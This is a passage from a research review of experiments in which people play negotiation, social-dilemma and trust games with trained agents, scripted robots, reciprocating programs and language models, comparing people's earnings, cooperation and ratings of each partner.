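McKee and colleagues did not publish average scores for each agent in Coins, but Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported what the person, the agent and the pair earned in a negotiation experiment. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, 583 people each bargained with one of six trained agents. People earned more with agents trained with a fair reward than with the usual selfish agent. They earned at least as much with a selfish agent that had trained against a stubborn partner.

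### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In the task, called DealOrNoDeal, two players negotiate by text over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. Because their values differ, a good split can give the pair well over 10 points in total. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

The usual way to train an agent for this task dates from 2017. A program first learns to imitate recorded negotiations between people. One copy of it then keeps learning, with its own points as the reward, while a fixed copy stands in for a person. Because about 80 per cent of the recorded negotiations ended in a deal, the fixed copy agrees to almost anything. In one dialogue from Chawla and colleagues, it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it, while the learning copy took everything else for 8 points.

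An agent that trains with such a partner has no incentive to learn to compromise. When two agents trained this way negotiate with each other, they repeat their demands until time runs out. People who negotiate with one of these agents often walk away.

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to change the reward to

$$U = x_A - 0.75\max(0,\,x_P - x_A) - 0.75\max(0,\,x_A - x_P),$$

where $x_A$ is the agent's points from the deal and $x_P$ is its partner's. This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula for inequity aversion, with the same weight on being behind and being ahead. For an agent that is ahead, it simplifies to $0.25x_A + 0.75x_P$, so another point for the partner is worth three times as much to the agent as another point of its own. For an agent that is behind, each extra point for the partner counts as a loss of 0.75.

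The formula is therefore quite different from the sum of both players' points, which none of the six agents learned from. The next table works out what three deals would be worth to an agent under each reward:

| Agent's and partner's points | Own points | Fair reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 and 10 | 7 | 4.75 | 17 |

The fair reward discourages the lopsided deal, but it also puts an even split of 10 points slightly above a deal worth 17.

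The other remedy was to change the agent's training partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained one selfish agent and one fair agent with the agreeable simulated person. They then used each of these two agents as the fixed partner for training a new selfish agent and a new fair agent, which made six agents in all. Both sides got zero if a training dialogue reached 20 messages without a deal, so an agent with a stubborn partner could learn that holding out might leave it with nothing.

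The participants were native English speakers in the United States, and each negotiated once. They earned about $2 for a ten-minute task and could win one of fifteen $10 prizes, with better odds if they did well and made an effort. This incentive was much weaker than in the Coins studies, where participants earned money for every point.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint score | Failed deals | Joint score when they agreed |
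|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Simulated person | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 12.82 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 12.96 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 13.39 |
| Fair | Simulated person | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 12.35 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 12.67 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 12.01 |

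The top row shows the standard selfish agent. The person's points, the agent's points and the joint score were all higher with each of the three fair agents. Across all six agents, people averaged 5.73 points with the fair ones and 5.16 with the selfish ones ($p = 0.03$), and the joint scores were 11.67 and 10.72 ($p = 0.02$). The agents' own points did not differ significantly, so the fair agents' small lead there may be chance, but there is no sign that fairness lowered their scores.

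The fair agents' advantage came entirely from reaching agreement more often. In completed deals, the standard selfish agent and its human partner jointly earned slightly more than any fair agent and its partner. If the selfish agent had reached agreement as often as the fair agent that trained with the same simulated person, its joint score would have been about $0.95 \times 12.82 = 12.2$ instead of 10.3. This somewhat overstates the quality of its deals if the negotiations that broke down had the least to gain.

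The selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent failed half as often as the standard one, and its deals were worth the most to the pair. Its joint score was 0.18 points higher than the best fair agent's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so the two are indistinguishable.

Two of the printed dialogues suggest why the selfish agent's deals were better. In one, a person cared only about the single book on offer. The selfish agent first asked for the ball and the book, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats, which gave it 7 points and left the person with all 10. In the other, a person opened by offering a fair agent both balls and one of three books, and the agent accepted at once. The two books the person kept were worth nothing to them but 2 points each to the agent, so the agent could have had 8 points instead of 4 without the person losing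 any. That deal would also have earned a higher reward under the fair agent's training, but the agent didn't ask for it. Negotiations with fair agents were also shorter, averaging between four and five messages, compared with more than six for every selfish agent.

### How people rated the negotiators

After the negotiation, participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. Both ratings were higher for the fair agents than for the selfish ones ($p < 0.0001$). Of the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner got the best ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

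Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference in satisfaction to the extra points that people earned with fair agents, but those points can't explain all of it. The published statistics imply that fairness raised satisfaction and liking by roughly 0.6 standard deviations each, but people's points by only about 0.2. People also earned the most with the selfish agent that was trained with a selfish partner, yet its ratings only came close to those of the fair agents. Perhaps people dislike haggling even when it ends well. Here, too, someone who knew only the ratings would misjudge how much more people earned with fair agents, and possibly how the best agents ranked by people's earnings.

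The participants had also answered a standard questionnaire on their social value orientation. Chawla and colleagues found no significant difference in how the agents performed with prosocial people and with more self-interested ones. In a game where either side can refuse an offer, generous and selfish people may have much the same reasons to accept or reject it.

### Changing the reward or changing the training partner

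The best selfish agent's results suggest that prosocial rewards are unnecessary in some games, but not in all. When a person can refuse a bad deal and leave the agent with nothing, even an agent trained only to maximise its own points has to offer something the person will accept. In those games, selfish and prosocial agents have reason to behave similarly.

Players in Coins cannot refuse in this way. The selfish Coins agents also trained with selfish partners, which were copies of themselves, but they never learned restraint. Restraint earns an agent nothing from a greedy partner, whereas compromise is the only way to earn anything from a stubborn negotiator. Training with a tougher partner should improve a selfish agent's behaviour only where that partner's response reduces what selfishness earns.

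The results also suggest that the choice of training partner matters less with the fair reward than with the selfish one. Joint scores stayed between 11.39 and 11.91 with the fair reward, but ranged from 9.79 to 12.09 with the selfish reward. The worst of the six agents was the selfish one trained with a fair partner, presumably because it had learned to exploit a partner that gave way. The fair reward would therefore be safer for a designer who can't be sure of simulating people well, although it may produce a lower joint score than the best selfish agent achieves.

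The researchers trained one network for each combination, so a quirk of a single training run could account for part of this pattern. In nearly 30 per cent of cases, the person and the agent entered different final deals, which the researchers corrected by hand or, in a few cases, discarded. The scores measure each agent's total effect on its human partner, but they can't separate the direct part from the response part, because every deal depends on what both sides do.

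The agents are now mostly of historical interest because they were small recurrent networks. Chawla and colleagues left large language models to future work. The researchers also tried training one agent with several kinds of partner that were still learning, but the training was unstable. The natural next test would have been to train an agent on the summed score against a stubborn partner. Its reward would favor finding the 17-point deal, and it would experience what happens when it asks for too much.

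### Rewarding an agent for responding to its partner

Another way to make an agent considerate is to reward it for letting the other player's behaviour affect its own. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026) trained agents this way in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, without rewarding them for their partner's score. The agents are therefore not strictly prosocially trained, but the researchers hoped people would do better with them.

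The researchers used a game based on two people meeting in a corridor. The players start at opposite ends of a small grid and walk towards each other, stepping left, right or straight ahead. Each player gets a random goal, either to meet the other or to pass by, and doesn't know the other's goal. If the goals match, both players succeed or both fail, and if the goals differ, one succeeds and the other fails.

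The agent's reward was $r + \phi\,TE$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward for reaching its goal. $TE$ stands for transfer entropy, which measures how much the partner's past moves help to predict the agent's next one:

$$TE = H(\text{next move} \mid \text{own past}) - H(\text{next move} \mid \text{own past and partner's past}).$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone who ignores the partner thinks an agent is equally likely to take any of three next steps, but someone who has watched the partner can predict the step with certainty. The transfer entropy is then $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. It is zero if watching the partner doesn't help predict the agent's next step. Jiang and colleagues trained one agent with a positive $\phi$, so that it sought to be influenced, one with a negative $\phi$, so that it resisted influence, and an ordinary one with $\phi = 0$.

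In simulation, the positive reward made agents much more successful when their goals matched. Two ordinary agents succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time, an ordinary agent and a positive one 77.0 per cent, and two positive agents 91.7 per cent. When the goals conflicted, the positive agent's openness put it at a disadvantage, and it won only 36.6 per cent of rounds against an ordinary opponent.

The effect was much smaller with people than in simulation. Twenty-six participants played 100 rounds with each agent. When the goals matched, they did significantly better with the positive agent than with the negative one ($p = 0.022$). No comparison with the ordinary agent was significant, so the study shows that seeking influence is better for people than resisting it, but not that it helps them compared with an ordinary agent. Replacing the ordinary agent with the positive one multiplied the odds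 of success by about 1.9 in simulation and by about 1.1 with people. The simulated partner had trained alongside the agent for 30,000 rounds, which is a common reason for such a gap.

Participants' answers to survey questions about the three agents didn't differ significantly either. Another 21 people walked towards a real robot that used the positive and negative policies. When goals matched, the difference was in the same direction but just short of significance ($p = 0.057$). When goals conflicted, people did slightly better against the negative robot.

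On a simulated motorway, cars with a strong positive reward drove faster, kept closer to the car in front and crashed more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such a car may close in on others to make them change lanes. This part of the car's reward does not depend on how other drivers fare, so the car can respond closely to them and still endanger them.

### Learned agents that punish and forgive

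The earlier analysis of repeated games suggests that a conditional cooperator should do better with selfish people than an agent that never retaliates. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a conditional cooperator for games like Coins by combining the cooperative and selfish policies they had trained in self-play. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from cooperating, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

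The agent tracks gains rather than particular moves, so it doesn't punish a partner for cooperating in an unusual way. This should suit human partners, who won't move around a room of coins exactly as a trained copy of the agent would.

People would still have to understand the punishment. In the simple version of Coins with ten coins of each colour, two considerate players each earn half a point for every coin that appears, and two greedy players earn nothing on average. A person who takes one of the agent's coins gains 1 point, so the punishment must last for at least two more coins to cancel that gain, which takes nearly seven seconds at about 18 coins a minute. Someone who doesn't connect the punishment with the coin they took may think their partner has turned selfish, and may act selfishly in return.

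*Maintaining cooperation* distinguishes its aims from those of a 2017 project by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, which, unlike the paper, focused on human partners. A later agent, described in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), bases its choices on results and ignores what a partner's move might reveal about the partner's plans. In Coins it worked as well as the earlier kind of agent, cooperating with cooperators while avoiding exploitation. It also took part in a tournament among agents in four games. These results make conditional agents good candidates for a trial with people, but they can't show whether people would learn to cooperate with such an agent or come to resent it.

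### A planner for a network of people

People gain the most from agents that arrange a game instead of playing in it. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that recommends which members of a group should be connected. Its reward depended partly on how much the players had earned, and it had no earnings of its own.

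Sixteen people at a time played for real money over 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected. Cooperating cost 0.05 units for each neighbour and gave that neighbour 0.10. If a player has $n$ neighbours, of whom $m$ cooperate, the player earns

$$0.10m - 0.05n \text{ by cooperating, or } 0.10m \text{ by defecting}.$$

These payoffs make the game a social dilemma. After each round, the planner saw who had cooperated and suggested links to make or break, though the players could refuse.

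The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives. One left the network as it was, one recommended random changes, and one followed a rule that grouped cooperators together and cut them off from defectors. Across all the groups, about 70 per cent of players cooperated in the first round.

| Recommendations | People | Groups | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
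| Random | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Grouping cooperators | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

Groups with the trained planner also accumulated more than the others and shared it fairly equally. The planner linked cooperators to one another at almost every opportunity and broke up links between defectors. Early in the game it often connected defectors to cooperators instead of isolating them, and it became more protective of cooperators later. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

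Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout, so the planner didn't get people to cooperate by making it more profitable. The researchers suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform played a part. The result is relevant to whether people will exploit an agent that never retaliates, although the generous neighbours here were other people, not agents.

Learning was useful for finding the planner's strategy, but running it doesn't require a neural network. A simple rule that imitated the planner worked about as well in 14 further groups. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in round 1 and 72.2 per cent in the final round. When the researchers instead reproduced only the number of links, without regard to who had cooperated, cooperation declined.

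### An allocator of a shared resource

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had their agent control a pool of 200 units and decide how much to give each of four players in every round. The players kept as much as they liked and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent before going back into the pool. The pool couldn't exceed 200 units, and the game ended if the pool emptied.

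If the agent hands out the whole pool, the players have to return $200/1.4$, or about 143 units, to refill it. Together they can keep the other 57 units every round indefinitely, but each player would earn more right away by keeping everything. The agent's reward was the total the four players kept over the game.

Koster and colleagues compared it with a family of simple rules. In a round where the pool holds $R$ units, player $i$ receives

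$$e_i = w\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_i$ is what that player returned in the previous round. At $w = 1$, everyone gets the same, and free riders lose nothing relative to the others. At $w = 0$, shares are proportional to what players returned, so anyone who once returns nothing is shut out permanently.

In the first experiment, with 160 groups of four, games with equal shares usually collapsed quickly. With proportional shares, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. Players earned about 150 per cent more with the trained agent than with the proportional rule, which was the best of the simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) of a little over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional rule.

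The agent shared generously when the pool was full and became stricter when it ran low. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a larger offer to draw them back. Its punishments were brief and reversible, like those of the conditional agent for Coins, but it could withhold a player's whole income in a single step. *Deep mechanism design* describes this use of incentives and penalties as one role for a planner in a social dilemma. A Coins agent has no comparable way to make selfishness unprofitable, and it also competes with the person for coins.

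These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a co-player's reward becomes prosocial. They also compared a trained planner to fixed rules, not to a planner trained for a selfish purpose, so unlike Coins and the negotiation study, they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

They are more informative about how to prepare an agent for people. Both planners trained on simulated players that the researchers had fitted to human behaviour in the same game. Koster and colleagues had collected that behaviour under many allocation rules, and their simulated players closely predicted the results of the human games, even for a rule missing from the data. Chawla and colleagues' simulated person was also based on human records, but those records contained few broken deals and no encounters with a relentlessly greedy agent. A simulation of people needs to cover how they react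 to the kinds of behaviour an agent might learn, including bad behaviour.

Koster and colleagues distilled the trained allocator's strategy into the formula above with $w = (R/200)^{22}$, which makes shares equal when the pool is full and almost proportional once it falls to 180 units. They compared this rule with a retrained version of the agent, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more with the agent, but their earnings were less equal. They found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. They had read a clear account of how the rule worked, but only a statement of the agent's aim. They may therefore have preferred the rule because of the explanation, the greater equality or both, and they didn't have to give up any money to state that preference.

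## Experiments with robots and programs that follow a fixed cooperative rule

When a robot or program follows a script, the experimenter knows exactly how it will behave with every participant. If people treat a generous script differently from a selfish one, they are responding to the script. Results with trained agents are harder to interpret, because changing an agent's reward may change its speed, route and mistakes as well as its generosity.

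In these experiments, the partner's prosocial behaviour is scripted rather than trained, so the results apply to a trained agent only if it behaves towards people as the script does.

### One generous robot and one selfish robot

In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues had each participant play a public goods game with two talking robot heads. A public goods game is a social dilemma in which each player can contribute to something that benefits the whole group or benefit from others' contributions without adding any. The three players were a band that released five albums. Before each album except the first, each player improved either their instrument skill, which helped the album succeed, or their marketing skill, which could only raise their own income from a successful album. If three albums failed, everyone lost all their income. One robot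 always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing.

Dice decided whether an album succeeded. Each point of instrument skill gave a player one six-sided die, which averages 3.5, and the band's total on the last album had to match that of three twenty-sided dice, which averages 31.5. By then the generous robot had five dice and the selfish one still had one. A participant who had chosen the instrument twice had three, so the band's nine dice also averaged 31.5 and the album had a roughly even chance of success. If the selfish robot had chosen the instrument every time, the band would have averaged 45.5.

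The researchers had secretly scripted the dice rolls. The first four albums alternated between failure and success for everyone. The fifth succeeded for half of the participants and failed for the others, who therefore lost the game. Winners and losers saw the same robots make the same choices. Nothing the participants did could change the result, so the study can't show whether people earn more with a generous partner.

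The participants were 70 people at the offices of a large energy company, aged 22 to 63. After the game they rated each robot from 1 to 7 for warmth, for competence and for how much discomfort it caused. They also rated how far each player's strategy, and chance, explained the result, and chose one of the robots for a hypothetical future game. The competence scores after a win in this table are worked back from the published averages:

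| | Generous robot | Selfish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.23 | 3.51 |
| Discomfort | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| Competence, after a loss | 4.88 | 3.62 |
| Competence, after a win | about 4.7 | about 4.2 |
| Chosen as future partner, after a loss | 34 of 35 people | 1 of 35 |
| Chosen as future partner, after a win | 21 of 35 people | 14 of 35 |

Participants found the generous robot warmer and less discomforting than the selfish one, whether the band won or lost. They differed significantly in how competent they found the two robots, how much they blamed them and which they chose as a future partner only after a loss. Losers blamed the selfish robot's strategy (5.43 out of 7) much more than chance (3.54), their own strategy (3.27) or the generous robot's (2.74). Winners credited all four about equally.

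Winners may still have slightly preferred the generous robot. They rated it about half a point more competent ($p = 0.063$), and with only 35 people, a split of 21 to 14 is too close to even to be conclusive. But the jump from 21 to 34 is large, and the robots' behaviour can't explain it. People seem to forgive a selfish partner more readily when its selfishness hasn't visibly harmed them.

The Coins studies left open whether people choose partners by their behaviour or by the game's outcome. Correia and colleagues changed the outcome while keeping the behaviour the same. Warmth ratings hardly changed, but preferences changed a great deal. A preference recorded after one game may therefore depend partly on luck, at least when the stakes are all or nothing and it is obvious who is to blame.

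People rated the generous robot as more competent than the selfish one, whereas in Coins prosocial agents seemed less able than selfish ones. Correia and colleagues had expected the selfish robot to seem more competent because it made more money. The results probably differ because people judge competence by what a partner contributes to their own goal. The generous robot visibly helped the band, while a prosocial Coins agent that walks past a coin just seems to have missed it.

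Participants chose the cooperative option 60 per cent of the time, and 8 of the 70 always did. Because every team included both robots, it is impossible to tell how much of this cooperation was a response to the generous one.

### Criticism from a robot

In *Walk the Talk!*, Correia, Chandra and colleagues used the same game and the same pair of strategies, but had one of the robots object whenever the participant chose marketing, with lines such as "If you play like this, our team will never win." Everyone lost the game. The critic was the generous robot for 22 people and the selfish robot, which was itself doing what it criticized, for 24.

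The selfish robot made people more uncomfortable when it hypocritically offered criticism (a discomfort rating of 3.83) than when it didn't (2.71). Criticism didn't significantly change how people rated the generous robot for warmth, competence or discomfort.

It's less clear that complaining changed how people played. The total number of cooperative choices did not differ significantly between the two groups. Right after their first criticism, 13 of 18 people criticized by the generous robot cooperated, compared with 9 of 20 criticized by the selfish one ($p = 0.09$). Many participants also cooperated after a failed album and defected after a successful one, so the scripted album results may have masked the effect of the criticism. There was no group without a critic, and participants weren't paid, so we can't tell from this study whether criticism would persuade people to give up money.

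### A robot that gives way

*Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) tested a robot that adjusts to its partner. In each round, a person and a small humanoid robot each had 10 units of money and decided how much to invest. After seeing the first choices, the robot could revise its investment, and then the person could revise theirs. A second robot, the banker, tripled the total and returned a share of it to be split equally, minus a penalty equal to the gap between the two investments.

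The robot's first choice was normally 3 or 4 units away from the person's. A "collaborative" robot then moved close to the person's choice, while a "fixed" robot stayed near its own first choice. The 96 participants, whose average age was 20, each played 20 rounds with each kind of robot. Zanatto and colleagues counted a round as cooperative if the person's revised choice was closer to the robot's final one. People cooperated in 48 per cent of rounds with the collaborative robot and 44 per cent with the fixed one ($p = 0.023$).

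Zanatto and colleagues describe this as rewarding cooperation and punishing selfishness, which seems too strong. The fixed robot was stubborn more than selfish, since the penalty was as large for the robot as for the person. The measure also has two biases, in opposite directions. A round counted as cooperative if the robot matched the person's choice exactly and the person stayed put, and only the collaborative robot made exact matches. The fixed robot ended up further away, so people had a larger penalty to reduce by moving towards it. Given these biases, a difference of 4 percentage points is too small to interpret confidently.

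Whether the robot talked and gestured made a bigger difference. People cooperated more with a silent robot when the banker was generous (52 per cent of rounds, compared with 43 for a talking one), but more with a talking robot when the banker was mean (51 per cent, compared with 38 for a silent one). The collaborative strategy made the robot seem more intelligent and credible overall, but no more likeable or trustworthy.

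### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people take advantage of machines in particular by comparing how participants treated a person and a program that behaved alike. They first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in a game, then had the program cooperate with the same probability. The program therefore did not always cooperate, but if participants treated it differently from a person, the reason had to be that they knew it was a machine.

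In nine experiments, 1,975 US residents each played one round of one game. They knew whether their partner was a person or an AI program, and most participants in the first experiments read that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do.

The clearest results come from the Trust game. The first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The other games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, which is like the Prisoner's Dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

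| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the program as from a person. But they cooperated significantly less with the program in three situations where they could gain by defecting on a cooperator: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and the second player's turn in Trust. Mistrust can't explain why second players in Trust cooperated less, because they already knew that the program had cooperated.

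Based on the published choices, second players who received the decision earned more on average with the program (about 90 points) than with a person (77). However, the pair's joint outcome was lower with the program, at about 114 points compared with 130.

The Stag Hunt results help rule out rivalry as the main reason. In that game, a player who defected against a cooperator would finish 50 points ahead of the partner but earn 50 points less than by cooperating. People who simply wanted to beat the machine might have defected anyway, but most cooperated.

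A first player in Trust might cooperate for selfish reasons, hoping to turn 30 points into 70. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which cooperating was plainly kind, because the partner who did so risked a loss and could gain nothing extra. The participant then chose between taking two stars each and keeping all four, with each star worth 50 cents. After a person's kind move, 43 per cent of participants shared, compared with 22 per cent after the same move by a program. Those who took everything felt much less guilty if the partner was a program ($p = 0.0003$).

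Four of the experiments repeated Trust and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in Trust, even when they had read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. The effect in Chicken was weaker, and participants were more cooperative in general, which Karpus and colleagues partly attributed to the pandemic.

In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the project, warns that people will exploit a robot once they realise it will cooperate no matter what. Her warning goes a little beyond the evidence, because nobody in these experiments met such a robot or heard that their partner would always cooperate. The last move in the Trust game comes close to that situation, since the partner has already cooperated and can't retaliate. Exploitation was common there, but a third of people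 shared with the program even though they had nothing to gain by it.

### The same games in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared the results with those from 604 people in the US experiments.

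| Cooperation rate | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither difference between person and program was significant in Japan, but that doesn't rule out that people there exploit machines more than they exploit people. Among participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with AI across the two games combined. If that gap is real, a study of this size would detect it only 23 per cent of the time.

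There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game, where the gap between person and program differed significantly between the two countries ($p = 0.006$). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap did not differ significantly among people who expected cooperation ($p = 0.33$). Karpus and colleagues also cite a British study that found the same exploitation as in the United States.

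They suggest that feelings may explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt at 0.7 on average after exploiting a cooperative program and 1.5 after exploiting a person. People in Japan averaged 2.5 after exploiting a program and felt about as guilty after exploiting a person. Perhaps more people in Japan think that a machine can be wronged, or imagine that somebody is harmed when it does badly. The study didn't test either idea.

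### Why some Coins players felt guilty

The guilt that some Coins players reported is easier to reconcile with these results than it first seems.

Participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments felt less guilt toward machines than toward people, but they still felt some. The average was 0.7 with a standard deviation of 1.4, on a scale that starts at zero, so some people felt a good deal of guilt even if most felt little. Nobody played Coins with a partner described as human for comparison, and a few guilty players among several hundred would fit both sets of results.

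Neither nationality nor the amount of harm explains the conflict. The Coins players were also US residents, and the harm was similar relative to the gain. When a person takes one of the agent's coins under the canonical rules, the person gains 1 point and the agent loses 2. When the second player in Trust exploits the partner, the player gains 30 and the partner loses 70.

The amount of contact could matter. A Coins player spends at least a minute watching an agent leave their coins alone, and in two of the studies meets it three times. In Trust, the program cooperates through a single choice shown on a screen. People may see restraint as more generous when they watch it happen, but no experiment has tested this by varying only the amount of contact.

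The average guilt ratings of exploiters also leave out the people who exploited no one because they expected to feel guilty. In the US Trust game, only a quarter of second players exploited a human partner, and they were presumably among the least troubled by it. Two-thirds exploited the program, so they were a much more typical group. Those who exploited a person still reported more guilt, which suggests that Americans' feelings about exploiting people and machines differ more than the ratings indicate.

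Researchers could test this directly by having Coins players rate their guilt on the same scale, with half of them believing that the agent was a person. They should also record what the players do next, since guilt felt only after taking the coins doesn't help the agent unless it changes how they play later.

### A program that reciprocates and explains itself

Conditional cooperation gives people a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on guilt. The best-known test of it with people used S++, a program for repeated games that learns which of several strategies works with its current partner. With some of these strategies, the program offers a compromise and punishes a partner who doesn't stick to it.

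In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a person who defects on a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3. Much like the conditional agent for Coins, one of S++'s punishing strategies then defects until the person's total, counting from that round, is lower than it would have been under cooperation. If the person keeps defecting, they have $5 + 1 = 6$ points after one round of punishment, the same as after two rounds of cooperation, so the punishment continues. After another round they have 7 points instead of 9, and the program offers cooperation again.

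S++ did very well with other programs. In a comparison of 25 algorithms, it was the only one near the top on every measure and at every game length. Its results with people were disappointing. Across four repeated games, a person and S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.

The designers then let the program exchange short messages with its partner before each round, and called the new version S#. Both players choose from a fixed list of phrases. S# uses them to propose a plan, warn that it will punish a breach, complain when one occurs and say when it has forgiven the partner. It bases these messages on the strategy it is following, so it usually does what it announces. It also considers the partner's proposals, but gives them less weight if the partner keeps breaking them.

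The three studies of these programs had 220 participants in total. In the last study, participants played three different games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair, and S# did about as well with people as people did with each other. S# is identical to S++ when it can't send messages, so the improvement came from communication, not a kinder strategy.

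Messages probably help because people can otherwise mistake punishment for selfishness. If the partner announces the rule in advance and says when the punishment is over, the person knows how to restore cooperation. Messages also help two players settle on the same compromise, even when neither is tempted to cheat.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. The main reasons were that people often abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always left them worse off, and that many of them broke promises. S#'s designers calculate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of programs if people had been as loyal and honest as S#.

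S# pursues its own payoff and was not trained to be prosocial. In the tests against other algorithms, S++ learned to exploit weak opponents. S# cooperates because cooperation raises its payoff when the partner can respond. It might exploit a person who cooperated unconditionally, so its good results with ordinary players don't guarantee that it would treat very trusting ones fairly.

Another important limit is that S#'s identity was hidden, and many participants couldn't tell it was a program. Reviewing earlier work, Karpus and colleagues report that cooperation with such algorithms collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine. They also describe a talking robot whose identity wasn't hidden. People and the robot cooperated more efficiently than people did among themselves, although people still cooperated with it less than with each other. Good communication may therefore offset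 some of the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine.

### Kindness with and without conditions

None of these experiments had people play the same game with both an unconditional and a conditional cooperator, so the evidence for choosing one over the other is indirect. Unconditional cooperation made the robot in the band well liked, even when the band did well enough that people tolerated its selfish teammate. But being liked does little to protect a partner from exploitation if the person can gain by defecting and the partner can't respond. In the US Trust game, most people kept everything, although they had expected the machine to cooperate and had seen it do so.

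Making a partner's cooperation conditional can help only if the person will interact with it again. In a single encounter, the outcome depends on how the person feels about exploiting a partner that has already cooperated, and those feelings appear to vary between countries and between people. In a longer relationship, a conditional partner that announces its rule seems better for the joint outcome.

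It is uncertain whether people would like such a partner as much. Punishment lowers their earnings, and S# expresses pleasure while it punishes, which won't make it seem warmer. The criticism experiment is somewhat encouraging, since the generous robot could object to selfishness without seeming colder, but it only complained and never took anything away. The missing experiment would compare three openly artificial partners over many rounds: one that always cooperates, one that reciprocates silently, and one that reciprocates and explains why. It would record both players' earnings and which partner people chose to play with again, because people may not choose the partner that most improves the joint outcome.

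## Experiments with language-model partners

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learn to predict text, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions and be helpful. When these models cooperate in a game, they usually do so because of that general training or a prompt, the written instructions that researchers give the model before play. Developers seldom reward them for another player's points. Experiments with these partners therefore show how people respond to a machine that behaves prosocially but provide little evidence about reward shaping.

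Language models tend to cooperate even when they aren't asked to be kind. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that chose at random. The models cooperated more overall than people had in earlier experiments. Most people defect where conditions discourage cooperation, but the models began by cooperating and stopped only after the opponent defected, much like the strategy known as grim trigger. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared small open models with people whose partners kept changing. The people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time. Several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, although their prompt asked them only to maximise their own points.

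In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play each other, scripted strategies and people. The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but GPT-4 tended to keep defecting after a partner defected once. A language model with no special prompt may therefore be closer to a conditional cooperator than to an agent that weighs both players' points equally.

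### Talking to GPT-5.2 before playing

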